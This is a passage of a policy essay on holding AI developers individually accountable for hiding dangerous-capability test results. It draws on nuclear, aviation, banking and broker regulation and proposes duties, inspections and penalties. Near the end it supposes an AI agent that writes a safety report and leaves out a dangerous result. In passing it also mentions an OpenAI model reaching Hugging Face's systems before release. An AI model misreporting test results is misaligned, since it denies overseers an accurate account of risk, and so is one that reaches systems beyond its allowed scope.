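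In 2020 NRC staff imposed another immediate ban, this one for five years on Joseph Shea, a former vice president of the Tennessee Valley Authority, over alleged retaliation against an employee, according to Nuclear Employer Alert's *NRC Board Grants TVA Executive's Motion to Aside Immediate Effectiveness*. That November a licensing board of NRC judges lifted the ban's immediate effect while his challenge continued, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (2020).

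### Fear of punishment and error reports

EHS Today described Siemaszko as the whistleblower in the Davis-Besse case. The jury convicted him for what he told the NRC, not for raising an alarm, but a colleague watching the trial could reasonably have concluded that it is safer to write nothing down. The main objection to punishing individuals in a dangerous industry is that plants, aircraft and hospitals become safer when staff report their own mistakes, and people who expect to lose their careers over a mistake will hide it.

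A pilot who misreads an instruction and flies 500 feet too high has ten days to send a report to NASA, which cannot punish her and removes her name before anyone else can use the report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish her, started the programme in 1975 and soon handed the reports to NASA because crews did not trust their regulator with them. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and dispatchers can report too, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

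If the FAA learns of the altitude error another way, such as from radar, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it waives the penalty. *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, by the law firm Shackelford, lists limits on this protection. The error must have been inadvertent, the waiver doesn't apply to crimes or accidents, and pilots lose it if the FAA has found another violation by them in the previous five years. Airlines run their own reporting schemes with the FAA, and the lawyer Conklin warns that these do not give blanket immunity either.

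Denmark provides some of the best evidence that protection matters. In 2001 it made reporting compulsory for air traffic controllers, promised them confidentiality and freedom from punishment, and made it an offence to break that confidentiality. Controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before, according to Peter Nørbjerg of the Danish air traffic service. The law introduced the duty and the protection together, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the protection alone.

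The aviation schemes address much of the objection by separating honest mistakes from deliberate violations, and the NRC's misconduct rule makes the same distinction. Someone who knowingly falsifies an inspection record was never going to report it, so punishing that person deters few reports. The NRC also usually waives the fine when a company finds and corrects its own violation.

A scheme that excludes deliberate acts still does not help a person who went along with a deception at first and now regrets it. And where the law punishes carelessness as well as intent, as a British banking rule does, an honest report can amount to a confession.

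### Senior managers in British banks

None of the three men charged over Davis-Besse was a senior executive. After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators similarly found it hard to hold bank leaders responsible because committees had made the decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, enforce it.

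The regime has three layers. Senior managers, such as a chief executive or head of risk, need a regulator's approval before they start. Firms must certify each year that less senior staff who could do serious harm, such as traders, are fit for their jobs. Basic conduct rules, including duties to act with integrity and be open with regulators, apply to nearly all staff, with exceptions such as cleaners and caterers.

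Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business that person answers for. If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can penalise the manager if it shows that they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The statement makes a named person responsible for a bank's decisions, roughly as an engineer's seal does for a drawing. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea in 2016. Firms also have to tell a person's next employer about conduct breaches in the previous six years.

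Neither regulator appears to publish a running total of cases. Three penalties are well documented, two of them against Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays from 2015 to 2021. In 2018 the regulators fined him £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that a supplier was ready for the bank's 2018 move to a new computer system, which locked many customers out of their accounts. His case is a rare example of a regulator penalising an individual for carelessness over a software project.

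Staley's second penalty concerned a letter that Barclays sent the FCA in 2019 about his links to the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley approved the letter, which said that the two did not have a close relationship and that their last contact was well before he joined Barclays. In emails he had called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban* (2025).

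The FCA found that Jes Staley had breached the rules on integrity, openness with regulators and disclosure by senior managers, according to the barristers' chambers Outer Temple. It fined him £1.8 million and banned him from senior roles in finance. He took the case to a tribunal, which upheld the ban in June 2025 after a 14-day hearing. The judge said he had "acted without integrity" but cut the fine by 40% because Barclays had already withheld shares from him, according to The Irish Times' *Jes Staley fails to overturn ban over Jeffrey Epstein links* (2025). The case took almost six years from the letter to the ruling, even though it rested on documents.

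### Weak enforcement or better conduct?

If there were only 10,000 senior managers throughout, three penalties in ten years would be a rate of 0.03 per 1,000 managers a year. The regulators may have imposed a few more penalties, but there were probably also more managers. By this measure, British senior managers face discipline less often than any profession except the members of computing societies.

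Supporters of the regime argue that it changed behaviour without needing many enforcement cases. In a survey for the PRA's evaluation, published in December 2020, about 95% of firms said it had a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. This is plausible, since a manager whose name is on a document has a reason to ask more questions. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and the survey couldn't compare them with similar firms outside the regime.

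The fines on companies are better evidence, and they suggest that enforcement is weak. If better conduct explained the low number of cases against individuals, fines on banks for poor controls should have become rare as well. In 2024 the FCA fined Starling Bank £29 million over poor controls against financial crime, which had let it open accounts for tens of thousands of high-risk customers. Every bank must name a senior manager responsible for those controls, but no manager at Starling appears to have faced a public penalty. The manager may have taken reasonable steps that failed, or the FCA may have judged that it could not prove otherwise.

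The 2013 law that created the regime also made it a crime to cause a bank to fail through reckless management, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Nobody appears to have been prosecuted for it. Some British managers may still behave better because they fear these powers, but that fear should fade if regulators hardly ever use them.

The government and the regulators now aim to halve the regime's overall burden on firms while keeping individual accountability, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). The first changes, listed in the FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026), mostly took effect on 24 April 2026 and adjust the paperwork for statements of responsibilities, references and criminal-record checks. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) also proposes that regulators decide applications for new senior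 managers within two months. They already do so for at least 94% of applications, so that change will make little difference.

A larger change needs legislation. According to Forvis Mazars' *Senior Managers and Certification Regime review* (2026), the Treasury plans to remove the certification layer and the yearly recertification of staff from statute. The regulators could then write their own, lighter rules. Senior managers would still have a duty to take reasonable steps.

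### FINRA and the public record of brokers

In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) regulates people who sell securities. FINRA is a private body that brokerage firms fund and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission oversees. It resembles a professional society, except that federal law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to belong to it. Individuals must pass exams and register through an employer. A firm breaks the rules if it hires someone FINRA has barred.

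Brokers can't escape FINRA discipline by resigning or refusing to cooperate, as members of ACM and IEEE can. FINRA keeps its authority over brokers for at least two years after they leave, and it can demand documents and testimony and bar anyone who doesn't provide them. When a broker leaves a firm, the firm has 30 days to tell FINRA why.

A regulator can penalize a company and its people in the same case. FINRA's *Disciplinary Actions October 2025* (2025) reports that FINRA fined a Utah firm $490,000. It also fined one of the firm's principals $25,000, suspended him from supervisory work for six months and ordered him to retake his exams. He and the firm have appealed to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

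In 2019 FINRA barred 348 people and suspended 415, or about 1.2 per 1,000 registered people. Enforcement has since declined. *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (InvestmentNews) cites a law firm's analysis that found FINRA filed 127 fewer formal actions in 2025 than in 2024, a drop of about 23%. That implies roughly 425 actions in 2025, about half the 854 in 2019. If bars and suspensions fell in proportion, there were about 380 in 2025. FINRA (2026) counts 639,723 registered people that year, so the rate would be about 0.6 per 1,000.

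That rate is an estimate and, as FINRA's *Key Statistics* notes, excludes cases that FINRA settled informally. But the number of registered people has grown since 2019, and it seems unlikely that misconduct by brokers halved in six years. The analysis attributes the latest fall to a deliberate "reining-in" of enforcement.

FINRA runs BrokerCheck, a free website where anyone can look up a broker's past employers, customer disputes, disciplinary record and some criminal matters. A bar from the industry stays on the record permanently. The public has no comparable national site for doctors, because the National Practitioner Data Bank is closed to patients.

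Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used these records to study American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, even though employers could see their records.

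Brokers can also ask arbitrators to erase a customer's complaint from BrokerCheck. Honigsberg and Jacob (2021) found that brokers who had succeeded were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct.

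## An enforcement structure for AI developers, part by part

The evidence supports a narrow structure. It would forbid anyone who works on the most capable models from falsifying or hiding the results of dangerous-capability tests, and give a public investigator the power to check compliance. The best-known proposals either go much further, by licensing everyone who builds commercial AI, or regulate only the companies.

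### Whether AI developers should need a licence

Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, makes the fullest case for a licence. Sharma argues that companies reward engineers for building quickly, regulators lack the expertise to stop them, and lawsuits over AI often fail. The proposal would therefore require a federal licence to build commercial AI products, with compulsory standards and tribunals that can take the licence away. An engineer whose manager wanted an unsafe product could refuse because building it would risk her livelihood. Compulsory records of design decisions, like a doctor's notes, would help show where a project went wrong.

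Sharma accepts that licensing boards tend to underenforce their standards, and quotes a complaint that professional discipline is "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated". As remedies, Sharma proposes generous funding, a board that includes members of the public and as many non-practising engineers as practising ones, and possibly enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission.

Deciding what the board would enforce is harder. Sharma's template is the American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, which thousands of experts took six years to write. A manual on dangerous capabilities that took that long would describe obsolete models. Sharma replies that professions mature by being made to agree on standards, and that banning the worst conduct helps even when the rest is unsettled. The second point is convincing, but banning the worst conduct doesn't require licensing.

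Choi (2024) asks in *AI Malpractice* whether courts should judge AI developers as they judge doctors, by the customs of their own profession. He thinks an occupation deserves that treatment if it depends more on judgement than exact science, even competent work sometimes causes serious harm, and society can't do without it. He had earlier argued that software developers qualify, but he found AI developers a less clear case, partly because he doubted in 2024 that AI services were essential. That doubt looks weaker now. For the time being he preferred strict liability, under which the maker pays for harm even without fault, as courts once required of aircraft operators. A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell agrees.

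Later that year, Choi put more weight on individual fault in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), which describes two ways such liability could work. If AI developers remain ordinary employees, their employers share the liability, though a company might avoid it by using contractors. If developers become professionals, they would need malpractice insurance, which nobody sells yet, and perhaps a licence. Choi worries that a licence would shrink the workforce while countries compete over AI, and suggests making it easier for people already in the field to enter the profession.

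Malpractice law is a poor fit here because it requires an injury. Choi gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody, who may get a traffic ticket but can't be sued for negligence. Similarly, malpractice law wouldn't cover someone who deleted a dangerous-capability finding until the deletion led to harm, which is little use when that harm might be a biological attack. American courts have also almost universally rejected claims of software malpractice, according to Tobey's *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI*.

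Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, doubts that medicine is a good model. Doctors share an aim and owe legal duties to their patients. They have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and boards and courts that can punish them. AI development lacks all of these. Its principles use words such as "fairness" that people can honestly interpret in conflicting ways. A developer may also never see the effects of a design choice.

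This argument is strong against relying on a code of ethics but much weaker against a specific rule. The NRC's rule against deliberate misconduct binds managers, inspectors and hospital staff who have no oath or patient in common. Mittelstadt is also open to regulating individuals, and suggests licensing developers, starting with those who build high-risk systems such as facial recognition for the police.

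Others propose an oath for developers. TIME's *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* would name it after Geoffrey Hinton, and Gosier (2026), in *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers*, reports the case for a code that would help developers resist pressure for profit. An oath is easy to adopt and might strengthen the resolve of developers who already want to refuse unethical work. But the experiment with ACM's code gives little reason to expect much from an oath without penalties.

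### Whether to regulate only the companies

An AI company decides what to test and when to release a model, and it has the money to pay for harm. Lawfare points out that such a company already owes a general duty to take reasonable care. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would extend negligence law to cover more of the harm that models cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) discusses reasons for channelling liability for the largest risks to the companies that develop the models, whose insurers might then press them to be careful.

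There is also a fairness argument against focusing on individuals. Mittelstadt warns that focusing on unethical individuals draws attention away from unethical organisations. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) adds that no single person intends or foresees what an AI agent does, and that thousands of people may have contributed to it. It suggests treating a poor safety culture as recklessness by the company itself, which would require changes to civil and criminal law.

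Company liability is necessary, but it doesn't punish the individual responsible. If a manager deletes a finding to meet a release date, shareholders pay the fine. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than an hour's revenue for a company that earns $10 billion a year. Some proposals would also weaken the threat of lawsuits. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would shield companies from tort claims over misuse by users if they accept private oversight. That would include claims over a user making a weapon with a model, which matter most here.

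The two kinds of duty are compatible. American nuclear law makes the operator and an industry insurance pool pay for a reactor accident, but the NRC can still ban an employee who lied.

### Whether to make dangerous work a crime

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much harsher proposal in September 2026. A person who broke or evaded its ban on artificial superintelligence could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place.

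According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six traits that could lead to superintelligence and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed any of them. One trait is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say today's models have. The criminal penalties would also apply to reckless violations.

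Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects to the ban itself. The ban poses a more serious problem for enforcement, because a tester who found a listed trait would be documenting a crime by her colleagues and possibly herself, and so would have a strong reason not to look. The bill's supporters could fairly answer that they want to prevent such systems, and that honest reports about a system nobody should have built are a poor substitute for prevention.

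Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* (2026) asks whether executives would take more care if they faced prosecution whenever their autonomous systems broke the law. They probably would, but a charge that doesn't depend on what the executive knew is hard to justify, and one that requires proof of recklessness may go unused, like the British offence of recklessly causing a bank to fail.

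### Who the rules would cover

An enforcement structure most needs to cover the people who test the most capable models, write their safety reports and approve their release. SB 53's whistleblower protection shows the risk of defining this group too narrowly. A licence for all AI engineers would be too broad, because it would regulate thousands of people whose work can't cause mass harm.

A reasonable compromise would apply a rule against deliberate misconduct to everyone who works on a covered model, including executives and contractors. Only the people who sign safety reports or approve releases would have to register with the regulator, and their signatures would work like an engineer's seal. The law could define a covered model by computing power, as SB 53 does.

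Sharma's proposal would need two changes. It leaves the board to decide whether testing counts as AI engineering, and it exempts research laboratories because they don't build for the public. But people discover dangerous capabilities during testing, and a model can do harm before release, as the OpenAI model did when it reached Hugging Face's systems.

### Three duties

The duties should be closer to the lawyers' rule on client money than to "avoid harm". Three would cover most of the problem:

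| Duty | Who owes it | What an investigator would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Do not knowingly falsify, delete or withhold a dangerous-capability result | Everyone who works on a covered model | The result existed, and the person knowingly changed it or kept it from someone entitled to see it |
| Report a result that someone has falsified or withheld | Everyone who works on a covered model | The person knew and told nobody within the deadline |
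| Do not punish anyone for recording, reporting or refusing | Managers and executives | The punishment followed from the protected act |

The first duty is to be honest about a test, whatever the test's quality. Choi thinks AI testing can give more objective evidence of care than ordinary software testing, because a neural network behaves fairly smoothly and a sample of its behaviour is informative. But he admits that models often do worse in the real world than in tests and can behave strangely under attack. A manager who thinks the test was flawed should be free to say so beside the finding, but not to remove the finding.

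Such a rule could discourage testing, since a company that runs no test has no result to hide. The duty to test therefore has to stay with the company. The definition of "knowingly" should also include deliberately avoiding the truth, which the NRC's rule didn't cover in David Geisen's case.

### Reporting and investigation

A tester could meet the reporting duty by telling a named safety officer in writing. Naming the officer makes it harder for people to assume that someone else is dealing with the problem. After a report, the officer would have to tell the regulator within, say, 15 days, the period SB 53 uses for critical incidents. Anyone could also go straight to the regulator.

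The regulator would need the power to demand documents and question people under oath, staff who understand models, and a secure way to handle weapons information. ACM has none of these. California's Attorney General would have to borrow most of the expertise. An industry-funded body like FINRA might start work sooner than a new federal agency, but it would depend on the companies it investigates. A federal agency with its own technical staff is the better option if Congress will pay for it.

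An enforcement body needs records as much as it needs powers. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation lowers a responsible company's legal exposure and makes oversight possible. The law should require companies to keep every draft of a safety report and the log of every dangerous-capability test for at least five years. Inspectors could then check a few reports a year against the logs. This would catch some deletions that no insider reported, and it is probably the largest improvement available over a system that waits for complaints.

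### Penalties and protection

Penalties could range from a private warning for a late report, through a public reprimand, to a suspension or bar from covered work. A company that employed a barred person on a covered model would itself break the rules, as a brokerage does if it hires someone FINRA has barred. Prosecutors would still handle cases of lying to the government.

AI developers can lose far more from dismissal than the programmer in the infusion pump example. If refusing an order carries a 20% chance of losing $2 million in shares, roughly the amount Daniel Kokotajlo risked, refusing costs $400,000 on average. If a developer who obeys has a 5% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be worth $8 million to match that, and hardly any ban would cost her so much. If inspections and saved drafts raised the chance to 50%, an $800,000 penalty would be enough. A ban of several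 years might cost a well-paid developer that much, though less if she could find other AI work.

With the same legal protection as in the pump example, refusing would cost $50,000 on average, and a $100,000 penalty would also average $50,000 at the 50% detection rate. Compensation would have to include shares as well as salary, and cover contractors.

Refusers also need lawyers early. An AI company might well pay a manager's legal costs, as Geisen's employer agreed to do, but not those of the tester who reported the manager. An annual fee of $210 per covered person, the amount that goes to Illinois's lawyer-discipline agency, would raise $4.2 million from 20,000 people, which could pay for a legal fund and a small staff. Companies should pay the fee because the public benefits, rather than the developers.

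### Publishing results

The regulator should publish yearly totals of reports, investigations and outcomes, and describe the conduct behind each penalty. It should name people it suspends or bars, since other employers need to know. Milder penalties could stay anonymous, as most of ICMA's do. The regulator would have to keep secret any technical details that would help someone build a weapon, but it could still disclose that a manager had hidden them.

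### The removed finding under these rules

Under the proposed structure, the tester whose manager deleted her biological-weapons finding is in a stronger position, because her original draft is still in the log. She tells the safety officer, who has 15 days to tell the regulator. If he doesn't, he has broken the rules too, and she can go to the regulator herself. The regulator's immediate task is to pass the finding to whoever can order safeguards on the model, because disciplining the manager will not make a released model safer.

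Investigators then compare the drafts, read the messages and have an independent biologist review the test. If the manager believed the finding and wanted to protect the release date, a bar of several years would be reasonable. If he honestly thought the test was bad, a reprimand might be enough, though he still broke the rule because he could have written his objection beside the finding. Drafts change all the time, so the rule should allow anyone to correct a mistake if they record the reason.

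The person who signed the report is harder to judge. If she knew about the deletion, she is as guilty as the manager. If she didn't, the judgment depends on whether she made the checks that a signatory must make, such as comparing the summary with the test log.

If the tester says nothing, she breaks the reporting duty. Punishing her severely would be a mistake, because it would give others in her position a reason to stay silent for good. A warning would be enough, with no penalty if she came forward before the investigators found the deletion.

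### How many cases to expect

No one knows how many people would be covered. Choi cites a 2019 estimate of as few as 22,000 highly trained AI specialists worldwide, or up to 300,000 people in the wider technical teams. The figures below assume 20,000 covered people and apply the rates found in other fields:

| Comparison | Rate per 1,000 a year | Cases a year among 20,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| ACM investigations under its code of ethics | 0.02–0.05 | 0.4–1 |
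| Penalties on British senior bank managers | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| All penalties by engineering boards | 0.05–0.5 | 1–10 |
| UK doctors restricted or removed | 0.45 | 9 |
| US brokers barred or suspended | 0.6 | 12 |
| Serious actions against US doctors, per licence | 0.81 | 16 |
| US lawyers suspended or disbarred | up to 1.6 | up to 32 |

An estimate of sixteen serious actions a year is probably too high for the three duties, because most doctors' cases involve poor care, prescribing or records. The ACM figure is probably too low, because the ACM has no investigators and receives few complaints. The NRC's record on deliberate misconduct is a closer guide. If the AI regulator opened 20 investigations a year and substantiated the same share as the NRC did in 2024 (nine of 50), it would make about four findings a year.

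Case counts this small are hard to interpret. If the true average were 0.7 cases a year, about half of all years would have none, and nobody could tell whether a year without cases reflected good conduct or an inactive regulator. The results of random inspections would be a better measure, because the regulator would know how many reports it had checked.

### Objections to punishing individuals

Past cases give some support to Mittelstadt's worry about blaming individuals. The people American courts convicted over Volkswagen's software and Davis-Besse were engineers and middle managers. The rules can reduce this risk. A junior who records an objection should be protected, and the person who gave the order should face the heavier penalty, as in the NRC's radiography case. Investigators should also start with the signatory and bring any case against the company at the same time. An executive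 who never puts anything in writing will still be hard to hold accountable.

Capture by the companies is at least as likely. Most people who understand the tests work for AI companies or hope to, and Thomas Girardi's friends inside the California bar show how close ties can weaken enforcement. Sharma's balanced board would help. The regulator should also have to give written reasons for closing a case, and a complainant should be able to ask a judge with security clearance to review the decision.

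Companies could move their testing abroad. The law can tie the duties to selling or running a model in the country, so that a registered person has to sign the safety report wherever the tests took place. Questioning a tester in another country would be much harder, and a barred developer could still work there. But an honest company could easily comply with a ban on falsifying results, so the ban gives companies less reason to move than the general licence that worries Choi.

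Open-weight developers, who publish a model's parameters for anyone to download, need different treatment depending on their size. Sharma exempts open-source communities, which is sensible for volunteers. A large company that publishes the weights of a covered model should have the same duties as any other, and it has a stronger reason to be honest because it can't recall the model. The structure does nothing about a lone hobbyist who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model, because he has no employer, publishes no safety report and has nobody to report him.

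Work by AI agents is the hardest case, and it is becoming common. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI use in research and development. If an agent runs the tests, writes the safety report and leaves out the dangerous result, no one has broken a rule against deliberate misconduct, because no person deleted anything.

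Whoever signs a report would have to answer for it, as the professor whose students submitted AI-generated citations answered to ACM. The signatory's duty should be limited to defined checks, such as reading a random sample of the logs, so that an honest oversight doesn't end a career. But if agents run 10,000 tests for each report, a signature will give little assurance about most of them. At that scale, the argument for putting the duty on companies is stronger.

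### What could come first

Companies could adopt much of this without a new law. An AI company's published safety framework could forbid anyone to delete a dangerous-capability result, and require the company to keep all drafts and have a named person sign each report. SB 53 would make those promises enforceable against a large company until the company rewrote its framework. The external auditors that six companies have agreed to hire could compare the reports with the logs.

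The next step would be to amend existing laws. California could extend SB 53's protection to all staff and contractors, and make it an offence for an individual to falsify a safety report. Congress could add whistleblower protection through the defence bill. Protection should come before the duty to report, because otherwise people would be legally required to risk their jobs.

The investigator, the register of signatories and the power to bar people would take longer because they need a new statute and probably a new agency. A general licence for AI engineers could wait until the regulator has a few years of inspection results and can tell whether the problem extends beyond the people who test and approve models.
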